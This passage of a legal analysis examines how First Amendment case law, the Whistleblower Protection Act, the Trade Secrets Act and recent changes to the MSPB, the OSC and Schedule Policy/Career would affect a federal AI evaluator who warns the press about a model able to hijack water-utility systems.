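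The majority had a fair point that agencies need to control the quality of their employees' work. An evaluator might test a model with its safeguards removed and write as though any customer could get the same result. A supervisor must be able to correct that report and, if it keeps happening, give the work to someone else. But Souter's approach would have allowed this too, since a careless employee would lose. The majority's better argument is that, under Souter's test, a judge might have to decide whether an evaluation was sound before ruling on whether the agency could discipline the evaluator.

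The majority also relied on whistleblower statutes to protect employees who expose wrongdoing. Souter called them a patchwork and noted that, at the time, courts had read the WPA to exclude statements made in the course of normal duties. Congress has since extended the act to many such statements, so the ruling weakens a CAISI civil servant's protection less than it first appears. It weakens an NSA evaluator's protection more, because the WPA does not cover NSA employees.

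The ruling left one possible opening for researchers, because the majority declined to decide whether the official-duties rule applies to academic scholarship and teaching. In *Kilborn v. Amiridis* (2025), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to apply it to a public university law professor's teaching and writing. A scientist at a state university who tests models under a research agreement could try arguing that the rule doesn't apply to that work either. That argument would be harder for a scientist at NIST to make, because the exception grew out of academic freedom at universities and the agency can say that it commissioned the research.

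### Could a general ban on speaking survive?

An agency could forbid all staff to discuss AI testing before any evaluator has spoken out. The closest Supreme Court precedent is *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), which concerned a 1989 law that barred nearly all federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles. The employees who challenged it included a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist at the Food and Drug Administration who reviewed dance performances.

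Because the ban discouraged speech in advance and affected a very large number of people, the Court required more from the government than it would in a dispute over one employee's discipline. The government had to show that the speech's "necessary impact on the actual operation" of government outweighed the interests of all affected present and future employees and everyone who might want to hear them. The government had some evidence of abuse by legislators and senior officials, but no evidence of misconduct by rank-and-file employees involving such payments. The Court held the ban unconstitutional for executive-branch employees below the senior grades. The Office of Government Ethics (1996) later reported that the Justice Department had concluded that no part of the ban remained enforceable.

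A rule against ever discussing AI testing would raise the same problem. It would stop an evaluator from explaining a published test method at a conference, or from complaining in a newspaper that CAISI's budget is too small, and the government would struggle to show that such remarks harm its work. But the employees in the 1995 case mostly spoke about subjects unrelated to their jobs, and the Court acknowledged that the government has more freedom to restrict job-related speech. CAISI's staff is also tiny compared with the federal workforce. A narrower rule covering only unpublished results from developers' unreleased models would have a good chance of surviving, because the government could point to a specific harm: companies might stop supplying the models.

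The June 2026 instruction to CAISI reportedly covers only the agency's own reports, so it does not restrict what employees say as private citizens. The Commerce Department's review of employees' private writing on work-related subjects is easier to challenge because it applies to employees speaking for themselves.

A challenge could take years. The immigration judges' union sued in 2020 over a Justice Department policy that required judges to get approval before speaking publicly about immigration. In June 2025 a federal appeals court sent the case back to a trial judge, and the parties were still arguing over whether the judges could sue in federal court.

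## Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean: unclassified warnings to the press

For a civil servant at CAISI, the WPA protects much of the speech that *Garcetti* left unprotected. It can cover both an internal report and a warning to a newspaper. The Supreme Court considered how far the act protects press disclosures in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who gave a reporter unclassified information that his agency's regulations required him to keep secret.

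### Cancelled missions during a hijacking alert

On July 26, 2003, the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential warning that al-Qaeda was planning to hijack passenger flights, possibly before the end of the summer. The department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employed the air marshals, briefed them in person. A few days later MacLean, a marshal based in Las Vegas, got a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. According to the Supreme Court's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), he thought the cancellation was dangerous, and illegal because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights.

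When MacLean asked about the cancellations, a supervisor told him that the TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He then went to a reporter at MSNBC, which published the story. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA had put marshals back on the flights.

The TSA learned who the source was only after MacLean appeared on television in disguise in September 2004 to criticise the marshals' dress code. Colleagues recognised his voice, and during the resulting investigation he admitted disclosing the text message. The agency proposed to fire him on three charges, two of them for dealing with the media without permission. The deciding official upheld only the third, unauthorised disclosure of "sensitive security information", and the TSA fired him in April 2006, according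 to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2009).

Sensitive security information is unclassified material that the TSA's regulations forbid people to disclose, including details of where marshals are deployed. The agency did not issue a formal order designating the text message as sensitive security information until more than four months after it had fired MacLean, but a federal appeals court still upheld the order. An evaluator who discloses information because it has no label could likewise see the government designate it as protected afterward.

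The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which decides federal employees' appeals, held in 2009 and 2011 that the WPA did not cover the disclosure. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to the board's decisions, disagreed in 2013, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

### Why an agency's regulation is not a "law"

The WPA does not protect a disclosure to the press if it is "specifically prohibited by law", or if an executive order requires secrecy in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs. MacLean no longer disputed that the TSA's regulations prohibited his disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled for him by 7 votes to 2, holding that a regulation does not count as "law" in this provision.

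Chief Justice John Roberts relied mainly on the act's wording. The act protects people who reveal a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", but the same sentence excludes disclosures prohibited by "law". Congress used the longer phrase nine times in that section, so the shorter one looked deliberate. The exception for executive orders requires action by the president, and Roberts thought it would be strange if the exception for disclosures prohibited by law let any agency impose secrecy on its own. He also pointed out that Congress had passed the act because it did not trust agencies to regulate their own whistleblowers. If regulations counted as law, an agency could avoid the act by writing a regulation against whistleblowing.

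The government suggested that "law" might at least include regulations that Congress had ordered an agency to write. Roberts replied that the government had found no dictionary, statute or case that used the word that way. The government's lawyer had also told the Federal Circuit that the phrase "means statute".

The Court then considered whether the statute authorizing the regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The statute required the TSA to prohibit disclosures that an official decided would be "detrimental to the security of transportation". The majority held that this authorized the agency to create a prohibition but did not itself prohibit anything. The government had conceded that MacLean could have revealed that marshals would be absent from important flights without specifying which ones. Roberts observed that this fine distinction came from the TSA's discretion, not the statute.

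The concession helps an evaluator whose warning omits the prompts and attack code, because even the government accepted that the public could hear about a security gap without the details an attacker would want.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed that regulations are not "law" but thought the statute itself prohibited the disclosure, because it said that the TSA "shall" prohibit such releases and left the agency only to identify which information was covered. She wrote that Congress could easily avoid the ruling by adding a few words that directly prohibited the disclosures. This weakens an evaluator's position, because a future law on AI testing could include such a prohibition.

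The government's practical objection also deserves weight. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2014) warned that an employee may not know about other threats, the measures already in place or the cost of the alternatives. For example, an evaluator's superiors at CAISI might have kept quiet because another agency is already negotiating a delay with the developer, and a newspaper story would ruin the talks. Roberts called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president.

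The ruling also means that most of the secrecy rules around an unclassified finding do not, by themselves, remove the WPA's protection:

| Restriction | Where it comes from | Effect on WPA protection for a disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 instruction to stop publishing evaluations | Management decision | None by itself |
| Commerce's rules on public communications | Department order | None by itself |
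| "Controlled unclassified information" label | Regulation and policy | None, unless a statute behind the label specifically forbids release |
| CAISI's agreement with a developer | Agreement between the government and a company | None by itself |
| Trade Secrets Act | Act of Congress | Probably removes protection for the information it covers |
| Classification | Executive order | Removes protection |

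The executive order of June 2026 is a harder case because it calls for nondisclosure requirements when developers share models under the voluntary framework. The government could argue that the order therefore requires secrecy for national defence. An evaluator could reply that the order leaves officials to write the terms, much as the aviation statute left the TSA to write its regulations. No court appears to have decided the point. The president could avoid the argument by issuing an order that directly requires secrecy for a defined set of test results.

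### What the evaluator must reasonably believe

The WPA's main test is in section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the US Code. An employee must reasonably believe that the information shows one of the following:

- that someone broke a law, rule or regulation;
- gross mismanagement;
- gross waste of government money;
- officials abusing their authority;
- a "substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety.

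The belief is reasonable if "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" could reach the same conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). The employee does not need conclusive proof, and the belief can turn out to be wrong. The employee also does not have to complain internally first. The Federal Circuit has accepted that the act covered a former US Park Police chief's disclosures to the Washington Post.

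When judging a danger, the MSPB considers how likely the harm is, when it may happen, and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing show whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm shows whether it is substantial.

The water-utility finding is strong on severity, because an attacker who controls a treatment plant could make many people ill or cut off their supply. On likelihood, the evaluator has a measured success rate and a test showing that the safeguards fail, which few whistleblowers have. But the agency can object that a model taking over a simulated plant does not show how often criminals would try it on a real one, or how often they would succeed. The evaluator would be more convincing if they acknowledged this and explained why the simulation was realistic than if they only predicted a disaster.

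Timing is the most debatable factor. The release is only ten days away, but nobody knows when the first attack would come. MacLean's warning concerned a plot that officials thought terrorists might carry out within weeks. The evaluator's best argument is that a delay could prevent the danger only if it came before the release, since criminals could start using the model on the first day. The argument would be stronger if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall the copies.

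A warning must also contain enough detail. The Federal Circuit (2023) held that a letter containing "general concerns rather than substantive details" was not a protected disclosure. An evaluator who told a reporter only that CAISI was ignoring "serious cyber risks" would probably be unprotected for the same reason. The evaluator would need to say roughly what the model did, under what conditions, and why its release would expose the public to that behavior.

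The act does not protect someone who merely disagrees with a lawful policy. "CAISI should require every developer to wait 90 days" is a policy opinion, whereas "This model can take over a water plant, its safeguards fail, and the release is in ten days" describes a danger. An employee who criticises a policy can still be protected if they reasonably believe that the information shows one of the listed problems.

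According to Law360 (2024), the Federal Circuit ruled in May 2024 that federal whistleblower law did not protect a former Environmental Protection Agency pediatrician and epidemiologist who publicly criticised the agency's plan to reduce lead in drinking water. An evaluator, however expert, who argued in general terms that the government's plans for protecting water systems from AI were inadequate would take a similar risk.

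### The 2012 amendments

Court decisions had made the WPA much less useful for internal reports. In 2001, for example, the Federal Circuit held that telling a wrongdoer about their own misconduct was not a "disclosure". Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. An employee no longer loses protection because they told a supervisor or someone involved in the misconduct, or because the information was already known. A disclosure can also be oral or made off duty, and a questionable motive does not disqualify it.

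The same law covers disclosures that employees make in the normal course of their duties, so the evaluator's original report to a supervisor can qualify. A stricter rule, which seems to be aimed at people such as investigators and auditors, applies to employees whose principal job is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". If they make a disclosure as part of that work, they must show that the agency acted in reprisal for it. Other employees start by showing that the disclosure contributed to the agency's action, which is easier. The ordinary rule should apply to a CAISI evaluator, because the evaluator tests products and a model's ability to hack a water plant is not in itself wrongdoing by anyone.

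The 2012 law also covers censorship of "research, analysis, or technical information", which includes efforts to distort or suppress such work. The law can protect an employee who discloses censorship if they reasonably believe the censorship will cause one of the problems on the WPA's list. An evaluator might use this provision if a superior ordered the failed safeguard tests removed from a report that officials were about to read. The June 2026 instruction is a weaker example, because an agency can withhold a report from the public without suppressing it inside the government. It would be a stronger example if withholding the report left water utilities exposed to a danger they could have fixed.

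The 2012 law also requires nondisclosure agreements to include a statement of whistleblower rights. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) lists this requirement among the bill's purposes. The statement tells employees that they keep their existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report to an inspector general or the OSC, and to use other whistleblower protections. An agency that enforces an agreement without the statement commits a prohibited personnel practice.

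Even if CAISI left the statement out, the evaluator would still have to obey any statute that independently required secrecy. An agreement that included the statement would ordinarily bind the evaluator but could not take away WPA protection for a qualifying disclosure.

### When a private company creates the danger

MacLean revealed a decision by his own agency, whereas the evaluator wants to reveal a danger in a private company's product. The act lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" with no stated limit on who caused it, but courts have been reluctant to protect disclosures about purely private misconduct.

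The Merit Systems Protection Board addressed this in *Covington v. Dep't of the Interior* (2023). Cathy Covington, a forester at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, saw Arizona's transportation department cutting down trees along a highway on Navajo Nation land in December 2013. She believed the Navajo Nation's forestry department was violating federal rules by allowing this without a timber sale contract. She shut the project down and reported her concerns to her superiors. The agency later decided the contract she was relying on did not cover the land, and returned her to a nonsupervisory job. In December 2014 it fired her, officially for mishandling government records.

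The department argued that the act did not protect Covington because the alleged wrongdoer was not part of the federal government. The board disagreed, holding that a disclosure about someone outside the government qualifies if it implicates the government's "interests and good name", and that her December 2013 disclosure did so. According to a summary by Midpage (2023), a later email warning that tree-harvesting projects might break environmental law did not qualify because she lacked a reasonable belief that a violation was imminent. The board sent the case back for a judge to consider whether the agency would have fired her anyway.

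The result is encouraging for evaluators, but later case law is less so. The Federal Circuit's *McCarthy v. SSA* (2025) concerned Eileen McCarthy, who processed disability claims for the Social Security Administration and suspected one claimant of fraud. Two colleagues concluded the claim did not need a fraud investigation, and her superiors repeatedly told her to approve it. She refused, and the agency later dismissed her, citing this refusal and other failures to follow directions.

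The OSC supported McCarthy in court. It argued that the act covers wrongdoing by private people and that, even if it does not, she should not have to show that officials were complicit. The judges rejected the first argument. They did not decide whether an employee must allege complicity or can rely on harm to the government's interests and reputation, because they thought McCarthy would lose either way. She had told her supervisors that she suspected the claimant of fraud, but had not claimed at the time that their instructions were improper. The nonprecedential decision does not bind later panels, but it shows how a similar argument might fail.

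An evaluator can avoid her mistake by describing the government's handling of a danger as well as the company's product. An evaluator who writes only "this company's model can take over a water utility" describes a private danger. A better message would add that CAISI tested the model, that officials received the result, and that nobody has asked for a delay or explained the decision. If CAISI's job includes finding such dangers, its failure to act on one plausibly implicates the government's good name.

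The evaluator could also call the inaction gross mismanagement, which the MSPB defines as action or inaction by management that creates a substantial risk of seriously harming the agency's ability to do its job. This claim avoids the private-party problem because the mismanagement is the government's. But it makes the policy-disagreement problem worse, since CAISI's managers might reasonably have decided that the developer's other precautions were adequate. The evaluator should therefore describe both the danger and the official response.

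The evaluator also has a textual argument that McCarthy did not. McCarthy's and Covington's cases involved alleged violations of rules, while a danger can exist without a wrongdoer. Congress listed danger separately, so it seems odd to require proof of government misconduct before protecting a warning about danger. But the Federal Circuit has described the act's purpose as encouraging employees to expose government wrongdoing, so it might read the danger category more narrowly. Neither ruling settles how that disagreement would apply to a dangerous AI model.

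### Does the Trade Secrets Act prohibit the warning?

An evaluator who overcomes the private-party problem still faces the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code. The act forbids federal employees to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", what they learn through their work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or apparatus. A convicted employee must lose the job and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

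The Supreme Court did not discuss this act in MacLean's case, but its reasoning suggests that the act counts as "law" because Congress itself imposed the prohibition and identified the kinds of information it covers. The aviation statute instead left an official to decide which information to protect.

The Federal Circuit's 2013 opinion supports the same conclusion. It contrasted the detailed wording of the Trade Secrets Act with the aviation law and cited *Kent v. General Services Administration*, a 1993 MSPB decision. *Kent* helps whistleblowers whose disclosures are prohibited only by regulation, because the board limited "law" to statutes and courts' interpretations of them, but it does not help an evaluator who discloses information that a statute plainly protects. The government urged the Supreme Court to disregard *Kent*, arguing that Congress may not have known about it, but the justices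 reached the same result on regulations by reading the WPA themselves.

An evaluator who claims that the WPA makes a press warning about a serious danger "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act is arguing in a circle, because the WPA protects a press disclosure only if no statute specifically prohibits it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court required authorisation under the Trade Secrets Act to come from a power that Congress had granted. The WPA restricts how employers punish employees, and it does not obviously give each employee the power to release companies' secrets. CAISI may be able to authorise publication if Congress has given it the necessary power, but an evaluator who disagrees with CAISI cannot exercise that power instead.

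The evaluator would do better to argue that the warning contains no protected business information. Disclosing that the model can take over a certain kind of control system is safer than disclosing the company's private test results, especially if the evaluator discovered the capability through CAISI's own tests.

Disclosure is not entirely safe, however. The Trade Secrets Act covers information that employees learn through their work or an agency's examinations, so it can cover a finding that the company did not hand over. The government could argue that a hacking result reveals how the company's product operates. The evaluator could answer that a dangerous ability is not a secret process, and that disclosing it does not help a competitor build the model. That answer seems good for a plain-language warning, but weaker for a table of scores that would help competitors compare their own unreleased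 models with this one.

The MSPB may find that a vague warning to a reporter does not describe a specific danger, but if the warning includes too much technical detail, the Trade Secrets Act may remove the WPA's protection. The best compromise is probably to name the model, describe the danger and the failed safeguards in ordinary language, and say that officials have not acted. The evaluator could give the scores and transcripts to an inspector general or the OSC rather than to the reporter.

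### What CAISI's agreements might change

CAISI's announcements do not include its full agreements with developers or establish which legal power each agreement relies on. The choice of power could affect an evaluator's rights.

One possibility is a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to work with a company. NIST used one for the AI safety consortium it created in 2024. The law on these agreements, section 3710a of Title 15, treats information from the company differently from information the joint research produces.

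By law, trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the company supplies shall not be disclosed. That looks like a direct statutory prohibition, so a whistleblower who gave such information to the press would probably lose WPA protection. But for results that the research itself produces, the laboratory's director "may" protect certain commercially sensitive information for up to five years. After MacLean's case, an evaluator could argue that this wording gives the director a choice and does not itself prohibit disclosure.

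In the water-utility example, the developer's description of how it trained the model would fall under the strict rule. CAISI's finding that the model took over a simulated plant might fall under the discretionary rule, but the evaluator would still have to show that the Trade Secrets Act did not prohibit disclosing it. If a CAISI agreement is not a cooperative research agreement, section 3710a may not apply to it.

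The agreement's own confidentiality clause matters less to WPA protection, because if an agency's formal regulations are not "law" under the WPA, its contracts should not be either.

### Protection at work and the risk of prosecution

The WPA bars agencies from retaliating through personnel actions such as dismissal, demotion or a significant change of duties, and the OSC and the MSPB enforce it. It is not a defence to a criminal charge. MacLean was trying to get his job back, and the Supreme Court did not create a general right to give unclassified government information to reporters. The ruling removed only one obstacle to his reinstatement, and nearly nine years after his dismissal he still had to show that his disclosure met the act's other requirements.

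Another law, section 1833(b) of the criminal code, gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress added the section in 2016. It also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. The immunity is from liability under federal and state trade secret law, which could plausibly include the Trade Secrets Act.

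But it does not cover a disclosure to the press. It may not cover even a confidential report about the water-utility finding, because releasing a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. The evaluator would be in a better position with evidence of a crime, such as evidence that the company had knowingly lied to CAISI about its safeguards. The evaluator could then report the suspected lie to an inspector general and include the technical evidence needed to investigate it.

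Even without a suspected crime, the evaluator could reasonably argue that a confidential report to an inspector general or the OSC is "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act, because Congress specifically provided for disclosures to those recipients in the WPA. That argument is much weaker if the evaluator sends the same scores and transcripts to a newspaper.

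## Rick Bright's complaint: what happens after retaliation, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

An employee whose agency retaliates against them for a protected disclosure must seek relief under the WPA through the OSC and the MSPB. Rick Bright, a vaccine scientist who lost his post at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, complained to the OSC and won a settlement fifteen months later. A CAISI evaluator would follow the same route today, but the president can now dismiss the leaders of both bodies at will.

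### From a transfer to a settlement

From 2016 Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs. In early 2020 he pressed his superiors to buy masks and fund work against the new coronavirus. He also resisted wide use of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, malaria drugs that President Trump was promoting for COVID-19 with little evidence that they worked. He gave a reporter internal emails about the drugs. In April HHS moved him to a narrower job on coronavirus testing at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

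Bright filed a complaint with the OSC on May 5, 2020, alleging that HHS had retaliated against him for these warnings and for his earlier objections to contracts he thought officials had steered to well-connected companies. HHS denied retaliating and pointed out that Bright himself had requested the emergency authorisation for the malaria drugs. He replied that he had acted under orders and had helped to restrict the drugs to hospital patients. An evaluator who signs a softened report as a compromise could later face the same objection.

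Within days, Bright's lawyers announced that the OSC had found reasonable grounds to believe that HHS had retaliated. The finding was preliminary and did not bind HHS. The OSC planned to ask HHS to give Bright his job back for 45 days while the OSC investigated, but HHS did not reinstate him. Ordinarily the OSC can ask a member of the MSPB to order a stay, which pauses the personnel action, but in May 2020 the board had no members.

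Bright testified to a House subcommittee on May 14. On October 6 he resigned from the government, saying NIH had left him with no meaningful work. HHS settled in August 2021, and his lawyers said the terms included back pay and compensation for emotional distress. He did not return to his old agency.

By then Joe Biden was president and the officials Bright had accused no longer ran HHS, which probably made a settlement easier. Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the WPA protected his emails to the reporter, or whether HHS would have moved him anyway.

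### From the OSC to a court

If an agency fires or demotes an employee, or suspends them for more than 14 days, the employee can usually appeal directly to the MSPB within 30 days and raise retaliation there. For a milder action, such as a transfer at the same pay, the employee has to complain to the OSC first. If CAISI merely moved the evaluator off testing work, the evaluator would have to start at the OSC, as Bright did.

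The OSC can investigate, negotiate a settlement, ask for a stay or take the case to the board. If it closes the case without acting, the employee has 65 days to take the case to the board. An employee can also do so after waiting 120 days without hearing that the OSC will seek a remedy. Employees can then ask the board for a stay, but they must show that they are likely to win.

An administrative judge who works for the board hears the evidence and decides the case. Either side can ask the board's members to review that decision, and the employee can go to a federal appeals court only after the board has finished. *The Merit Systems Protection Board’s Independence Is Dead* (Bednar, 2026) explains that Congress kept most of these disputes out of the ordinary trial courts because it had created a specialised and independent tribunal for them. Whistleblowers can appeal to the Federal Circuit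 or choose another federal appeals court.

An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay, legal fees and, since the 2012 amendments, compensation for harm such as emotional distress.

### What each side has to prove

The employee has to show that, more likely than not (the ordinary civil standard), they made a protected disclosure and it was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action. The disclosure does not have to be the main reason, and the employee does not need a manager's written admission of retaliation. They can usually meet the test by showing that the responsible official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards, which in the board's decisions can mean within a year or two.

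Suppose a newspaper prints the evaluator's warning, and three weeks later the supervisor, who knows the evaluator was the source, takes the evaluator off testing. If the disclosure itself qualifies, the evaluator has probably met this burden.

The agency can still win if it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action had the employee said nothing. This is a much higher standard than the employee has to meet. Judges look at how good the agency's stated reasons are, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

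Commerce's best argument would probably concern how the evaluator made the disclosure. If the evaluator had copied confidential test files to a home computer, the department could say that it disciplines anyone who does that. It would then need examples of such discipline, and a unit as small as CAISI may not have any. Because the department carries the burden of proof at this stage, a lack of examples would hurt its case more than the evaluator's. A vague claim that the team needed reorganising would be far less convincing, particularly if nobody had mentioned it before the article appeared.

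### How long it takes and how often employees win

Employees do less well in practice than these rules suggest. In 2024 the board granted 17% of petitions for review of a judge's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). In recent years the board has won more than 90% of the appeals that employees took to the Federal Circuit. These figures cover all kinds of employment disputes, so they are only a rough guide to whistleblower cases. Some employees with good claims will also have settled, as Bright did.

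FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process*, a column by a lawyer who represents federal workers, says an appeal reportedly takes five weeks to three months on average. That can only describe the simpler cases, since the forester Cathy Covington still had no final ruling more than eight years after her dismissal. The column also reports that the board received nearly 4,500 appeals between September 2025 and May 2026. The board's staff had fallen from 214 in 2018 to 174 in June 2025.

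Cases can also stop completely when the board has fewer than the two members it needs to make a final decision. This happened from January 2017 to March 2022, and Bednar puts the resulting backlog at roughly 3,800 cases. If Bright had refused to settle and either side had asked the board to review a judge's ruling, he would have waited until at least the spring of 2022 for a final decision.

### A board with two members

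The board lost its quorum again in 2025, after President Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic appointee. MSPB's *Board Members* dates the gap from April to October 28, 2025, when James Woodruff joined Henry Kerner on the board. Administrative judges kept deciding cases during those months, but an employee who lost before a judge could not get a decision from the board.

The third seat is still empty, so if either member steps aside, the board cannot decide the case and the judge's ruling stands automatically. By April 2026 the two members had stepped aside more than 140 times. Bloomberg Government found that this had happened in about 40% of workers' appeals against judges' rulings. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, complained that the board was "rubber-stamping" its judges' decisions.

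Kerner accounted for more than 100 of these recusals, nearly all in whistleblower cases. He ran the OSC from October 2017 to October 2023, including when it made its preliminary finding for Bright. A board spokesman explained that an employee the OSC had failed to help during those years might doubt Kerner's impartiality. That is a reasonable ground for recusal, and it would do little harm if the board had a third member, because the other two could decide the case.

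An evaluator who complained now would probably avoid this problem, since Kerner left the OSC three years ago. The spokesman also said that many of the early recusals came from the backlog and did not reflect the normal rate. A recusal hurts only the side that lost before the judge. If the evaluator had won, Commerce's petition would fail without a hearing. But the board has only two members, so one resignation or dismissal would stop its final decisions again.

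### The president's power to fire the referees

Congress allowed presidents to remove the board's members and the Special Counsel, who heads the OSC, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired Harris, a board member, and Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, in early 2025 without alleging any of these. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit because he did not expect to win in the Supreme Court. Harris continued hers, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that the limit on removing board members was unconstitutional. In January 2026 the full court declined to rehear the case.

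On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It voted 6 to 3 to overturn a 91-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The next day the Court refused to hear Harris's appeal (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Denies Petition By MSPB Member Seeking Removal Review*, 2026), which left the ruling against Harris in place.

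*Slaughter* did not clearly settle whether Congress can still protect ordinary civil servants. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the decision is best read as covering only the most senior officers, because older precedents on lower-ranking staff remain and the opinion does not mention them. But he notes that Roberts omitted the reassurance about the civil service that the Court gave in earlier cases, and that the government had argued for a power to remove every executive branch employee.

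An evaluator has a decent answer even on the broader reading. Evaluators run tests and report results, while the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the hacking threshold, so it would be a stretch to say that evaluators exercise the president's power. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman, a trial judge in New York, also resisted the government's theory, ruling against firings that rested directly on Article II, the part of the Constitution that sets out the president's powers. According to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, he wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". Other trial judges do not have to follow him, and a higher court could reverse the decision.

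The MSPB has been more receptive. In March 2026 it issued a ruling that lets agencies fire their in-house judges without cause, as Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) reported. That case involved immigration judges, who in the board's view influenced policy. The Justice Department has gone further, arguing that the board must follow the legal opinions of the department's lawyers. If courts accepted this, the department could tell the board how to read the WPA. It might write an opinion that the WPA does not cover disclosures about dangers created by private companies. The evaluator's case could then fail before anyone looked at the evidence.

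Stern and Dellinger, in *When One Door Closes*, argue that employees should now be able to sue directly in federal court. They say Congress sent employees to the OSC and the board on the understanding that both would be independent. Both writers have a stake in the argument, since Dellinger is the Special Counsel whom Trump fired and Benjamin Stern worked on his lawsuit. But an appeals court gave it some support in 2025, when it suggested in the immigration judges' free-speech case that the bar on direct lawsuits depended on the board and the OSC working as Congress had designed them. On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the appeals court had decided that case wrongly, according to the blog post *SCOTUS Order List* (2026). An evaluator should therefore plan on going through the OSC and the board.

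### Schedule Policy/Career

A separate change removes some employees from this system altogether. Schedule Policy/Career is a new category for career officials whose posts have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character. The statute that forbids retaliation excludes such posts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The sections that give most civil servants advance notice of a dismissal and a right to appeal to the MSPB also exclude them. Congress wrote those exclusions long ago, and in practice they applied mainly to political appointees, but the administration is now using them for permanent staff.

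The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the government, issued the final rule in February 2026. Under the rule, employees in the new category keep their protection against whistleblower retaliation, but their own agencies will enforce it instead of the OSC. Commerce would therefore decide whether it had retaliated against its own employees. Agencies received a template for an anti-retaliation policy and, in June, a sample termination notice, according to *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a memo by OPM's director (Kupor, 2026).

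On June 3, 2026, President Trump issued an order moving the first positions into Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, held by about 8,000 people. The administration originally estimated 50,000. Kupor told reporters that 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

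### Which AI posts are on the list

The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists four position descriptions at NIST, the agency that contains CAISI. All four are for policy advisers, two of them supervisory. The list does not name CAISI, and none of the NIST titles suggests a job testing models. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has one entry, "Special Projects Lead".

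A technical evaluator at CAISI therefore probably still has the WPA's full protection. That is less certain for a colleague who turns test results into policy advice, because the appendix lists jobs by title and number but not by NIST office, and several people can share one position description.

Agency heads can ask for more posts to be added to the list, although only the president can add them. Scientific jobs can be included, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had epidemiologists and physicians moved into the new category. OPM's final rule does not define a policy-making post. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier instructions counted work that involved "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with proposed regulations, guidance, executive orders" and other unpublished proposals. CAISI publishes draft guidance for comment, so many of its evaluators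 could fit that description.

The timing of a reclassification would also matter, because the statute excludes a post only if it had policy-making status before the agency acted against the employee. Commerce could not defeat a claim by firing an evaluator and then having the post reclassified. But the president could reclassify the post after the disclosure and before the dismissal. The evaluator might argue that the reclassification was itself retaliation, though it is unclear who would hear that argument.

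### Accountability and the critics' reply

The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who shape policy should not be almost impossible to remove. The order says barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could do so for seriously poor performance. These figures measure supervisors' beliefs rather than how often removals fail, but they describe a real frustration. OPM argues that easier removal will also help agencies deal with employees who are corrupt or bring partisanship into their work. The rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination, and agencies must still hire on merit.

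Bednar replies that many of the listed jobs concern procurement, budgets and personnel rather than policy. He thinks the administration started with a short list of mostly senior posts in order to win in court, and will add others later. He also argues that taking away job protection without notice and a hearing may violate constitutional due process.

The accountability argument explains why a president would want to remove a policy official quickly, but it is a much weaker reason for the agency accused of retaliation to judge the complaint. OPM can answer that Congress itself excluded policy-making posts from the statute. That answer depends on whether the posts on the list really involve making policy, which is one of the main disputes in the lawsuits.

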